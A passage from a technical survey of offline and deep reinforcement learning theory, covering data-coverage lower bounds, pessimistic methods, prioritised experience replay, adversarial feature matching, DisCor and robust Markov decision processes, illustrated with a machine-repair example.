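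A similar computational obstacle appears in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) presents two estimators with optimal tolerance to misspecification, but both are computationally inefficient for linear models, its test case. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) lists tractable offline learning under misspecification as an open problem. Steier also claims that existing guarantees assume exact realizability, but this overlooks the offline theorem for DBR.

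Even with an efficient algorithm, the offline theorem would need a finite C, which requires the dataset to include every state-action pair that the relevant policies can reach.

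## Can any training objective make up for states missing from the data?

If a state-action pair is missing from the data, the same data could have come from environments in which that pair has very different values. A training objective uses only the data, so it cannot determine which of those values is correct.

### Same data, different values

Suppose the machine's owner has never repaired it when it was worn. Then the data cover only three of the four rows, no matter how many transitions the owner records. At least three different machines would produce exactly these data. In the first, repairing a worn machine restores it, as before. In the second, the repair has no effect. In the third, the repair restores the machine and also earns a rebate of 6. The table gives Q* for each.

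| State and action | In the data | Repair works | Repair has no effect | Repair works and pays 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | yes | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| good, repair | yes | 4 | 3.5 | 6 |
| worn, run | yes | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| worn, repair | no | 4 | 1 | 12 |

Any estimate for the missing row is off by at least 5.5 for either the second or the third machine. Guessing 6, the middle of the possible range, requires no data and is off by at most 6. The missing row also makes estimates for covered rows uncertain. Running a good machine is worth 7 in one case and 12 in another, so any estimate of its value is off by at least 2.5 in one of them, even though the data show its reward and next state exactly.

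DRO cannot help here. Reweighting the data leaves the missing row's weight at zero. A Wasserstein ball can move weight to that row, but the learner then has to invent the reward and the next state. A larger network or longer training doesn't add the missing information either. Steier recommends reporting an interval for a policy's value when coverage is missing. If the machine starts out worn, the interval for always running it contains only the value 2. The interval for running it when good and repairing it when worn is 0 to 12, which is uninformative.

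A rare state causes the same problem until the sample is large enough to include it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) describes two environments that differ only in one state, which pays +1 in the first and −1 in the second. If a policy visits that state with probability 0.1, its return is either 0.1 or −0.1. If the state makes up 0.01% of the data distribution, a sample of 1,000 transitions misses it about 90% of the time. Reweighting can't help until the state is first observed, which takes 10,000 transitions on average.

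A function class can sometimes determine a value that is missing from the data. If the learner knows that Q* = w · (8, 4, 3, 4) for some number w, the row for running a good machine gives 8w = 6 + ½ · 4w, so w = 1 and the missing value must be 4. The lower bounds below show how far we can rely on this kind of extrapolation.

### Good coverage of the features is not enough

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) study how many samples are needed to estimate a policy's return over H steps. They assume that every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible, which keeps the leverage of every state-action pair at or below d, as an optimal design does. They do not assume that the data cover the states themselves. In ordinary regression,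 the first two assumptions are enough for accurate predictions everywhere.

For example, when d = 8, each step of the construction has four ordinary states and one hub. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's hub and the second to an ordinary state. A hub always leads to the next hub. The data cover the ordinary states evenly but never include a hub.

- **The features link the hub to the ordinary states.** The hub's feature vector is half the sum of the four ordinary states' vectors for the first action. If that action is worth v in each of them, linearity makes the hub worth ½ · 4v = 2v.
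- **The values double at every step.** Ordinary states pay nothing before the last step, so v is simply the value of the next hub. Each hub is therefore worth twice as much as the one after it.
- **The only evidence is a nearly fair coin.** In the last step, ordinary states pay +1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or 2^(−H). The first hub is worth 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

Detecting a bias of 2^(−H) takes on the order of 4^H observations, or about a trillion for H = 20. For general d, the lower bound is of order (d/2)^H, and it applies to every algorithm. It also applies to finding a near-optimal policy, which can be shown by adding an initial choice between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the construction.

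A robust objective has almost nothing to correct in this example, because the data are already evenly spread. Suppose worst-case regression reduced the error in the last step's mean reward to 0.001 in every ordinary state. After twenty doublings, the error at the first hub would be about 1,000, where the value is either 0 or 1.

Wang, Foster and Kakade also give two conditions that avoid the exponential growth: completeness for the policy being evaluated, and a small shift between the data at one step and the states that the policy reaches from the previous step's data. Let C_h be the largest factor by which this shift can increase the mean square of a linear function at step h. Their bound on the squared error of least-squares evaluation contains the product of all the C_h. Over 20 steps, this product is 6.7 if every C_h is 1.1, and about a million if every C_h is 2.

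With discounting, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine the values. In the example from Fujimoto and colleagues, the data contain a transition into a second state but none out of it. Assigning C to the first state and C/γ to the second gives no Bellman error on these data, whatever C is. A single feature, equal to γ in the first state and 1 in the second, represents all these pairs of values, so data from the first state cover the only feature direction but still leave C undetermined. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves more generally that unlimited data can be insufficient even when they cover every feature direction. Covering the features as evenly as possible reduces the number of samples required from infinite to exponential in d, the number of features.

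These constructions are artificial, but there is some evidence that errors also grow in practice. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested offline methods on a range of tasks, using features from neural networks already trained on the same task. Such features should help, since they have a good chance of representing the relevant values. The errors still grew substantially, and the methods were stable only when the data distribution was extremely close to that of the policy under evaluation. This evidence comes from the networks and methods of 2021, and it concerns policy evaluation more than the sup-norm error.

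### Covering every reachable state is not enough either

The hubs have an infinite concentrability coefficient, because policies reach them but the data do not include them. Even a finite coefficient would not solve the problem if the only other assumption were realizability. Chen and Jiang conjectured this, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*.

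In their construction, only the first action matters. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group within a very large set of intermediate states. Members lead either to X, which pays 1 at every later step, or to Y, which pays nothing. Non-members lead to Z or Y. No policy can reach a non-member from the starting state, but the data give every intermediate state equal weight. The data never include Z itself, although they include transitions into it. There are two cases:

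| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a member leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a non-member leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z at every step | 1/3 | 1 |
| Observed shares of X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of action 1, divided by γ²/(1 − γ) | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2, divided by γ²/(1 − γ) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

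Action 1 is better in the first case and action 2 in the second. The observed shares are the same in both cases, and the rewards in Z, which would tell the cases apart, are missing from the data. There are so many intermediate states that the learner will hardly ever see one twice, so it can rarely compare repeated transitions from the same state. It can't identify the group from the function class either, because members and non-members have the same value.

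The class contains only two functions, one for each case, and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm still needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. With 60 yes-or-no variables, there are about 10¹⁸ states, and the bound applies to datasets of up to about 52,000 samples. For datasets of that size or smaller, at γ = 0.99, the expected policy loss in the worse of the two cases is at least about 3 on a scale from 0 to 100.

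The consequence is worse for the sup norm. The two possible values of an intermediate state differ by about 24.8, so any estimate is off by at least 12.4 in one of the two cases. With 52,000 samples or fewer, every algorithm makes an error at least this large with probability at least 1/4 in some environment of the family. The error occurs at states that policies can reach and that the data covers well.

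This construction satisfies concentrability but not completeness. To be complete, the class would need a separate function for every possible hidden group. The logarithm of the class's size, which determines how much data is needed in the usual bounds, would then be proportional to the number of states.

A robust objective is designed for data in which important states are rare, but here no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data. The problem is that irrelevant states look the same as the relevant ones, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. Reweighting could remove the irrelevant states only if the learner already knew the hidden group. An online learner avoids this problem by trying both actions a moderate number of times and comparing the returns.

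The result depends on the transitions being random. If they were deterministic, the double-sampling problem would not arise, and Chen and Jiang's minimisation method would work under the same coverage and realizability assumptions.

Foster and colleagues prove a second bound for data from a mixture of distributions that real policies produce, because unreachable states in a dataset may seem unnatural. They replace Z with more layers of hidden groups, so that every policy reaches the informative reward with only tiny probability. The number of samples needed is then at least on the order of the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)), where C is the limit on the concentrability coefficient. At C = 640, the second term is about a million.

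### Complete trajectories help in some cases

Both results of Foster and colleagues concern separate transitions. Recording whole runs provides more information, because it shows which early states led to which later rewards. Whether this is enough depends on the task and on what the function class contains.

Jia and colleagues study how to estimate a policy's return when the function class is only known to contain that policy's Q-function. They show that the number of trajectories required can grow exponentially with the horizon, even with two actions and a concentrability coefficient that grows only polynomially.

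Jia and colleagues trace the difficulty to states that the function class cannot distinguish. When the data are also too sparse to distinguish these states, a learner can do no better than merge them and use their average behaviour. In the hidden-group example, merging makes action 2 appear to lead to Z three-eighths of the time, although it never does. The relevant concentrability coefficient is therefore that of the merged process, which requires data on Z. Jia and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds in terms of this coefficient.

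Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, obtain a positive result under a stronger assumption about the values, that every policy's Q-function is linear in d features. They also assume that the concentrability coefficient C is finite. Their method skips states where the choice of action makes little difference and adds up the rewards along the skipped stretch, which requires complete trajectories. Transitions between the remaining states are linear in the features, so regression can estimate the values one step back.

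Tkachuk and colleagues' learner finds a policy within ε of the best from the starting state, using on the order of C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear in this formula, but with C = H = d = 10 and ε = 1 it still gives 10¹⁵ trajectories. This is an upper bound, so far fewer may be enough. Tkachuk and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

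### Pessimism and coverage of one good policy

Another response to missing data is to seek a safe policy rather than accurate values. Pessimistic methods lower an action's estimated value when there is little data on it, which applies the idea behind the cautious bandit rule to sequential decisions.

Suppose the machine data contain only the optimal behaviour, which is running a good machine and repairing a worn one. A pessimistic learner gives the two missing rows their lowest possible value, 0, and estimates Q as (8, 0, 0, 4). Its sup-norm error is 4, but its greedy policy is optimal. If the missing row is instead the one for repairing a worn machine, the learner always runs the machine. When repairs work, this earns 2 from the worn state instead of 4, but the learner's estimate correctly predicts the 2.

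The main appeal is a weaker requirement on the data, called single-policy coverage. It means that C*, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's state-action density to that of the data, is finite. Unlike the usual concentrability coefficient, C* does not depend on any other policy.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, analyse a simple pessimistic rule from earlier work, for episodes of H steps with a fixed starting state and rewards between 0 and 1:

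1. Keep the value functions that nearly match their own Bellman targets, as in the exploration algorithm GOLF.
2. Among these, choose the function f with the lowest value at the starting state, where GOLF chooses the highest.
3. Follow the greedy policy of f.

Let Δ be the smallest difference in f between the best and second-best action in any state. If the class contains Q* and is Bellman complete, then with probability at least 1 − δ

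policy loss ≤ (H/Δ) · B

where B is at most √(C* · ln(|F|/δ)/n) times a polynomial in H. The proof is short:

- **The estimate is not too high at the start.** With high probability, Q* survives the first step. The chosen f therefore has a starting value no higher than the true optimum.
- **The optimal actions cannot look much worse than the greedy ones.** Along a run of the optimal policy, the starting value of f minus the true optimum equals the total Bellman error of f plus the total amount by which f ranks the optimal actions below its own favourites. The left side is at most zero, so the expected ranking total is at most the expected Bellman error in absolute value, which is at most B.
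- **Disagreements are rare.** Each one adds at least Δ to the ranking total, so the optimal policy meets one with probability at most B/Δ. Until then, both policies act identically, and afterwards the greedy policy can lose at most H.

This argument uses only the Bellman error along the optimal policy's runs, so data on that policy are enough. With H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, keeping the loss below 1 requires a B of 0.01. The theorem does not bound the value error at other state-action pairs.

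Requiring a gap Δ is awkward because two actions are often almost equally good. Liu and colleagues prove that realizability, completeness and single-policy coverage are not enough by themselves. In their example, the learner first chooses between two actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1, and one has a mean reward higher by Δ. The better action leads to a state where the action in the data gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a state where the action in the data gives 0, and of two actions missing from the data, one gives 1 and the other −2. With perfect knowledge, the two first actions differ in value by only Δ, but a learner that picks the worse one and then takes the action in the data loses about 1.

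The first choice leads to one of many intermediate states, so the learner will rarely see the same one twice and cannot trace where each choice leads. It must either detect the difference Δ or collect enough data to see repeats. For a policy loss of at most ε, this takes at least on the order of min(√S, 1/Δ²)/ε samples, even though the class has only four functions, C* is at most 2, and the data narrow down Q* quite well. The difficulty is choosing a safe action when several value functions remain plausible.

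The form of pessimism also matters. Suppose two value functions remain plausible for a single decision:

| | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 0 |
| Second function | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Under the rule above, the learner selects the second function, whose best value is lower, and takes y. If the first function is correct, the learner loses 1. If it instead compares the worst case of each action, which is 0.49 for x and 0 for y, it takes x and loses at most 0.02. This is robust optimisation again, but with the worst case taken over environments that fit the data instead of over reweightings of the data. Liu and colleagues design a similar method whose guarantee depends on the gap in Q* rather than the gap in the function the learner selects.

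Other assumptions can replace the gap or completeness. Liu and colleagues need no gap if the objective penalises departures from a reference policy, and the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work. However, the penalty changes what counts as optimal, so the guarantee is for the penalised return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) aims to avoid both completeness and coverage of all policies. This line of work adds a second function class, which must contain the density ratio between the optimal policy and the data.

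All these methods still need data that cover a good policy. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline learning theory, points out that without a coverage assumption, neither completeness nor realizability for every policy makes the required sample size independent of the number of states. According to Steier, without a bound on coverage, no method can consistently improve on the policy that collected the data.

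## Does training harder on high-error states help deep Q-learning in practice?

Reweighting cannot add missing transitions, but a deep Q-learning program collects its own data and can choose which stored transitions to train on. DQN keeps the last million transitions in a replay buffer. After every four new transitions, it trains on 32 drawn uniformly at random from the buffer, so it uses each transition eight times on average. Many later programs draw transitions with large errors more often. This is how something like worst-case training came into practical use, although the method's inventors wanted faster learning rather than robustness.

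### Prioritised experience replay

The standard method, prioritised experience replay (PER), comes from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. It draws transition i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

Here δᵢ is the TD error when the network last trained on the transition, and the small constant ε gives every transition some chance of being sampled. At α = 0 the sampling is uniform, and as α grows it gets closer to always choosing the transition with the largest error. Schaul and colleagues avoid that extreme because a transition with a small error on its first use might never be sampled again, random rewards cause large errors that training cannot remove, and a network that keeps training on the same few transitions overfits to them.

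Sampling by error also changes the values to which the network converges. To correct for this, PER multiplies each update by

wᵢ = (1/(N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. The exponent β rises to 1 by the end of training. Ignoring ε, sampling and correction together give a transition an influence proportional to |δ|^(α(1−β)). For example, compare a transition with an error of 1 to one with an error of 0.1. At the initial Atari settings of α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, PER draws the first 4 times as often, but the first has only 2.3 times the influence. At β = 1 their influence is equal.

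PER is therefore a mild adversary that weakens during training. With squared loss, weights proportional to |δ|^a maximise the expected loss among all weightings with the same average kth power, where k = 1 + 2/a. PER starts at about k = 6.6, which makes it a much weaker adversary than the χ² ball, where k = 2. Once β reaches 1, the expected update is the same as under uniform sampling, so PER affects only how quickly and smoothly the network learns.

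Schaul and colleagues also tried PER without the correction on a supervised task. They removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 and tested on a balanced set. Prioritised sampling made fewer mistakes than uniform sampling and came close to a run in which the researchers had multiplied the errors on the rare digits by 100. It did this without any information about which digits were rare, which is the benefit DRO is meant to provide.

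The Atari experiments with prioritized experience replay (PER) kept its importance-sampling correction. With scores scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human gets 100%, PER raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48% to 106% and improved scores on 41 of them. PER also raised the median for Double DQN, a version of DQN that overestimates values less, from 111% to 128% over 57 games and roughly doubled the speed of learning. These games are nearly deterministic, and the algorithm clips rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, so noise and outliers could do little harm.

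### A test on problems with known values

Atari scores cannot show whether the values are any closer to Q*. The closest experimental test of that is the 2019 study by Fu and colleagues, who used eight small problems for which they could compute Q*. These were four grid worlds, a chain of states with a single reward at the end, a pendulum and a car on a hill with discretised states, and a random graph of 256 states. They ran three variants of fitted Q-iteration:

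- **Exact:** the network fits the true expected target at every state-action pair.
- **Sampled:** the network fits targets estimated from sampled transitions.
- **Replay:** the samples come from a buffer of past experience, much as in DQN.

As noted earlier, very few of their runs diverged, so the quality of the values that the runs settled on matters more here.

In the exact variant, runs differ only in how they weight state-action pairs. Equal weights, the average distribution of all past policies, and weights proportional to the Bellman error gave the highest returns across network sizes. In general, returns were higher when the weights were spread more evenly. Weighting by Bellman error did no better than equal weights. It also changed the training distribution from one round to the next more than any other scheme, but such changes had little correlation with returns.

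Sampling adds the risk of overfitting. In the replay variant, an intermediate number of gradient steps per sample gave the highest returns. The sup-norm bounds require a very close fit to the expected targets, but fitting a handful of sampled targets that closely can make the policy worse.

### Adversarial feature matching

Fu and colleagues then built a weighting scheme around the sup norm, called adversarial feature matching (AFM). In each round it solves

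minimise over Q: the maximum over p of E_p[(Q(s,a) − y(s,a))²]

subject to ‖E_p[Φ] − E_μ[Φ]‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the target from the previous round, and Φ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, used as features. A second network, the adversary, produces the distribution p. The constraint keeps the average features under p close to their average under μ, which is either the replay buffer or a uniform distribution.

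Without the constraint, the adversary would put all its weight on the pair with the largest error, and the learner would minimise the squared sup norm of the fitting error. Because y stays fixed during each fit, this is the repeated worst-case regression that diverges in the two-state example, not direct minimisation of the Bellman error. Fu and colleagues had more practical reasons for the constraint. Neural networks have trouble minimising the sup norm from random batches, and broad distributions had done best in the earlier experiments.

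Suppose three equally common states have a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2, and ε = 0. The adversary must then keep the average feature at 1. It can put all its weight on the middle state, but it can put at most half on either end state, in which case the other half must go to the opposite end. It can move weight freely between states with identical features. The network cannot tell such states apart, so the game pushes it to learn features that separate them. If every state has its own feature, as in a table, p must equal μ and the adversary cannot reweight the states at all.

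The constraint also removes the adversary's effect in the two-state example, where the features are 1 and 2. With equal data and ε = 0, AFM reduces to least squares. At γ = 0.99 the values still diverge, but they grow by 18.8% per round instead of 32%. The drawback of the constraint is that AFM no longer controls the largest error.

The next table shows returns in the replay variant as a fraction of the optimal policy's return, for networks with two layers of 16 or 64 units.

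| Training distribution | 16 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Uniform over state-action pairs | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Current policy's own distribution | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Weights proportional to Bellman error | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| PER | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| AFM, reweighting uniform samples | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| AFM, changing which samples to draw | 0.43 | 0.51 |

PER and AFM roughly doubled the returns of uniform weights. The differences between the two are too small to rank them, since each figure is an average over only five random seeds. With 16 units, the current policy's distribution scored highest, but it is usually infeasible to compute. Weights proportional to the Bellman error, which resemble PER without its correction, did far worse than PER. A stronger emphasis on large errors therefore probably doesn't explain PER's success. Even the best method earned only about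 half the optimal return, so there is little reason to think its values were accurate everywhere.

Fu and colleagues also tested AFM on three simulated robots. They used TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that train a separate network to choose continuous actions. AFM improved TD3 substantially and SAC slightly. PER did not work well on these tasks.

### When the target is wrong

A large TD error shows that the estimate and the target disagree, but either may be wrong. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) starts from this problem. In a bandit, a learner that overestimates an action tries it, observes the true reward and corrects its estimate. In Q-learning, the target is itself an estimate, so training on a transition can make a correct value wrong.

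The machine example shows both effects. Suppose again that every estimate is correct except the value of running a worn machine, which is estimated at 5 instead of 3.

| State and action | Estimate | Target | True value | Bellman error | Error of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | 8 | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| good, repair | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| worn, run | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
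| worn, repair | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

PER raises the weight of both rows with a Bellman error. Training on the worn machine improves its value, moving it from 5 towards 3.5, but training on the good machine moves a correct value of 8 towards 8.5.

Kumar and colleagues ask which training distribution would minimise the value error in round k, averaged over the pairs that the current policy visits. They minimise an upper bound on this error and obtain

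p(s,a) ∝ exp(−|Qₖ − Q*|) · |Qₖ − TQₖ₋₁|

The first factor reduces the weight of pairs whose value would still be far from Q* after the fit. The second favours pairs with a large Bellman error, as PER does. Giving more weight to pairs with large errors therefore helps where the targets are accurate, but can do harm where they are not.

The two approaches agree in some cases. If all values start at zero and the only reward comes at the end of an episode, only the final transition has an error. Its target is exact because no state follows it, so both approaches would train on it first. They differ when the network is randomly initialised, because it then has errors everywhere, most of them measured against meaningless targets.

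Neither factor in the formula is available before the fit. DisCor therefore trains a second network to estimate the error that has built up along the chain of targets:

Δₖ(s,a) = |Qₖ − TQₖ₋₁|(s,a) + γ · E[Δₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]

Kumar and colleagues replace the Bellman-error factor with a constant, so the practical algorithm keeps only the target-error factor, which PER lacks. The weight of a transition is then proportional to exp(−γ · E[Δₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]/τ), where a′ is the action that the current policy takes in the next state s′, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. With exact target errors, the algorithm would reduce the weight of both running rows in the machine example, which would protect the correct value of 8 but also delay the correction of the 5.

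They also prove a lower bound for training on the current policy's data or on a replay buffer. In a family of tree-shaped problems with 2^H states, convergence takes on the order of γ^(−H) rounds, even if every transition is available and the features can represent Q* almost exactly. For H = 20, this is about a million rounds at γ = 0.5 but only about 1.2 at γ = 0.99, so the bound is weak at the discount factors practitioners normally use.

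The experiments are more persuasive. On small problems with known Q*, the average value error often rose or stalled for long periods under ordinary sampling, while DisCor generally reduced it. Weighting by Bellman error worked poorly when rewards were sparse. DisCor also often did better than SAC on six simulated robot-manipulation tasks, where PER performed poorly. When one network was trained on ten such tasks together, DisCor's success rate was 50% higher than SAC's. On the standard simulated-robot benchmarks the gain was small. These results don't bound the largest error, because DisCor targets the average value error over the state-action pairs the policy visits.

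### Sampling is a change of loss

Drawing a transition twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its gradient. From this, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, derive a general rule that every prioritised scheme has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling with some other loss. If the original loss is |δ|^τ/τ, its gradient has size |δ|^(τ−1). PER multiplies this by a factor proportional to |δ|^(α(1−β)), so the equivalent loss is proportional to

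|δ|^(τ + α − αβ)

With squared loss and β below 1, the power is above 2, so the estimate that minimizes the loss is no longer the mean of the targets. Suppose one state-action pair has ten noisy targets, nine of 0 and one of 10. The correct estimate is their mean, 1.

| Original loss and sampling | Equivalent power | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, uniform | 2 | 1 |
| Squared, PER with α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 1.66 |
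| Squared, PER with α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Absolute, PER with α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest error only | infinite | 5 |

Raising errors to a higher power brings the loss closer to the sup norm, but it also lets a single lucky reward distort the value estimate more, as with DRO on noisy labels. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute PER's poor results on simulated robots to this bias, since the usual algorithms there minimise squared error. DQN normally uses the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. Combining it with PER at the initial Atari settings produces an effective loss that raises large errors to a power of only 1.36.

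Fujimoto and colleagues propose two corrected methods. LAP uses the Huber loss and draws transitions with priority max(|δ|^α, 1). PAL draws them uniformly and changes the loss so that the expected gradient is the same as LAP's. Any difference between the two must therefore come from the sampling.

They found no meaningful difference on five simulated-robot tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid, TD3 scored 6,437 on its own, 5,629 with PER, 7,856 with LAP and 8,266 with PAL. The improvement came from the loss, which grows more slowly than squared error for errors above 1. Large errors therefore had less influence than under least squares, whereas DRO would give them more.

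The choice of sampling method did matter across ten Atari games, where the median gain over Double DQN was 24% with LAP, 15% with PER and 7% with PAL. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this may be because some of these games have long horizons and sparse rewards. When rewards are rare, replaying the few informative transitions more often spreads their effect to earlier states sooner.

### Prioritisation since then

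More recent evidence is less favourable to PER. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) confirms that PER can spread value information faster when values are stored in a table, but with neural networks it can cause large spikes in error. Updating the targets less often, or estimating the expected TD error instead of using single noisy samples of it, avoids the spikes but generally does not beat uniform replay. In the paper's control tasks, no prioritised variant was consistently better than uniform sampling. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) reports a similar result on CartPole, a simple balancing task, where PER needed fewer episodes but the final policy was not always as good and training took about two minutes instead of 20 seconds.

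Much current work looks for a better signal than the TD error. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses uncertainty, because a TD error can be hard to distinguish from noise that training can't remove. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) also calls the TD error noisy and unreliable, and favours unfamiliar transitions instead. It describes an earlier method, LA3P, that trains the value network on transitions with large errors and the policy network on those with small ones. PER is still used, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it for training language models.

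Few methods put explicit DRO weights on TD errors. One is CAR-DQN, in which Li and colleagues use softmax weights. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) applies DRO weights to samples from a replay buffer, but it uses them to train a network that compresses images rather than a Q-function. It argues that the instability of DRO gets worse in online reinforcement learning because the data change with the policy, and it smooths the weights with a separate network that learns slowly. As of October 2026, no experiment seems to have tested whether CVaR weights on TD errors reduce the sup-norm value error of a deep Q-network. Other recent work, such as *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025), takes the worst case over the next state instead of over the training errors, which changes the values the network is meant to learn.

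## Do robust Markov decision processes answer the question?

A robust Markov decision process is an MDP with uncertain transition probabilities. Its designer specifies a nominal model, usually the environment that produced the data, and an ambiguity set of alternatives around it. An adversary picks the model in this set that gives the policy the lowest return. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) laid the foundations of the theory for finite sets of states and actions. The theory is relevant here because its Bellman operator takes the worst case over the ambiguity set and still contracts in the sup norm.

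### The robust Bellman operator

Let U(s,a) be the set of next-state distributions that the adversary can choose from after action a in state s. The robust Bellman operator is

(T_rob Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · min over q in U(s,a) of E_q[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

A common choice for U(s,a) is a total-variation (TV) ball of radius δ, which lets the adversary move up to δ of the probability. The adversary moves it from the most valuable next states to the least valuable state in the whole state space. For example, suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, no state is worth less than 0, and δ = 0.2. The adversary lowers the chance of 10 from 50% to 30%, and the expected value falls from 5 to 3.

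The operator relies on (s,a)-rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary's choice at one state-action pair does not restrict its choice at any other. This assumption allows the minimum to appear separately in each row. Without it, computing the best policy is NP-hard in general. As Ma, Liang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the assumption can also make the policy too cautious because it ignores any structure that links the transitions.

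The contraction proof for tables extends to T_rob with one extra step. If two Q-functions differ by at most d everywhere, the original proof shows that their expected values under any fixed q differ by at most d. Their smallest expected values over U(s,a) therefore also differ by at most d. Multiplying by γ shows that T_rob is a γ-contraction in the sup norm, so it has a unique fixed point Q_rob, and applying T_rob repeatedly converges to Q_rob at every state-action pair.

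### The training distribution stays the same

*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning*, a paper on neural networks for robust MDPs, describes the framework as DRO integrated into sequential decisions. Supervised DRO is a special case in which the starting state has a single action that leads to a random input x. At x, the learner's action is its prediction, the reward is minus the expected loss, and the run ends. If the adversary chooses the distribution of x from an ambiguity set, a model's robust return is −γ times its worst-case loss over that set.

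In this translation, however, the model is a policy, and the adversary changes the environment in which it acts. In fitted Q-iteration, the model is a value function, and the training distribution μ determines where it is accurate. A robust MDP changes the targets at each state-action pair but does not change μ.

The machine example shows that solving one problem does not necessarily solve the other. Suppose the adversary's TV ball has radius δ = 0.8, so up to 80% of repairs can fail.

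| State and action | Q* | Q_rob |
|---|---|---|
| good, run | 8 | 7 |
| good, repair | 4 | 1.5 |
| worn, run | 3 | 2 |
| worn, repair | 4 | 1.5 |

An algorithm that finds Q_rob exactly has a sup-norm error of 2.5 as an estimate of Q*, and more data will not reduce it. Its greedy policy runs the worn machine forever, earning 2 in the actual environment instead of 4. An algorithm that finds Q* exactly has no sup-norm error, which is all that uniform convergence requires, but its policy keeps repairing the worn machine. If 80% of those repairs fail, that policy earns about 1.09 from the worn state, compared with 2 for running the machine.

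The two solutions come together as δ shrinks. Moving a fraction δ of the probability lowers an expected value by at most δ times the range of the state values, so T_rob Q* is within γδ · range of Q*. Since T_rob is a contraction,

largest gap between Q_rob and Q* ≤ γδ · range / (1 − γ)

This limit is 3.2 for the machine. With γ = 0.99 and values from 0 to 100, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires a δ of at most about 0.0001. An adversary that weak has almost no effect, so the original difficulty of learning Q* with a restricted function class remains.

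The robust problem is the ordinary one when δ = 0. An algorithm that solved every robust problem would therefore solve every ordinary problem, so the impossibility results for ordinary value learning apply to it too.

### Projection can undo the contraction again

Function approximation adds a fitting step after T_rob, just as it does after T. In the two-state example, the estimates for states 1 and 2 are w and 2w, every reward is zero, and both states lead to state 2. Suppose the adversary moves a fraction δ of the probability to state 1.

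If w is positive, state 1 is the less valuable state, so the adversary uses its whole budget and both targets become γ(2 − δ)w. Least squares with equal weights then gives

w′ = 0.6 · γ(2 − δ) · w

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the weight grows by 12.9% per round, compared with 18.8% without an adversary. If w is negative, state 2 is already the worst state, so the adversary does nothing and the growth is still 18.8%.

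Early work avoided this problem by restricting the discount factor. *Convergence of Distributionally Robust Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) mentions such results by Tamar and colleagues (2014) and by Badrinath and Kalathil (2021), and calls the restriction very severe.

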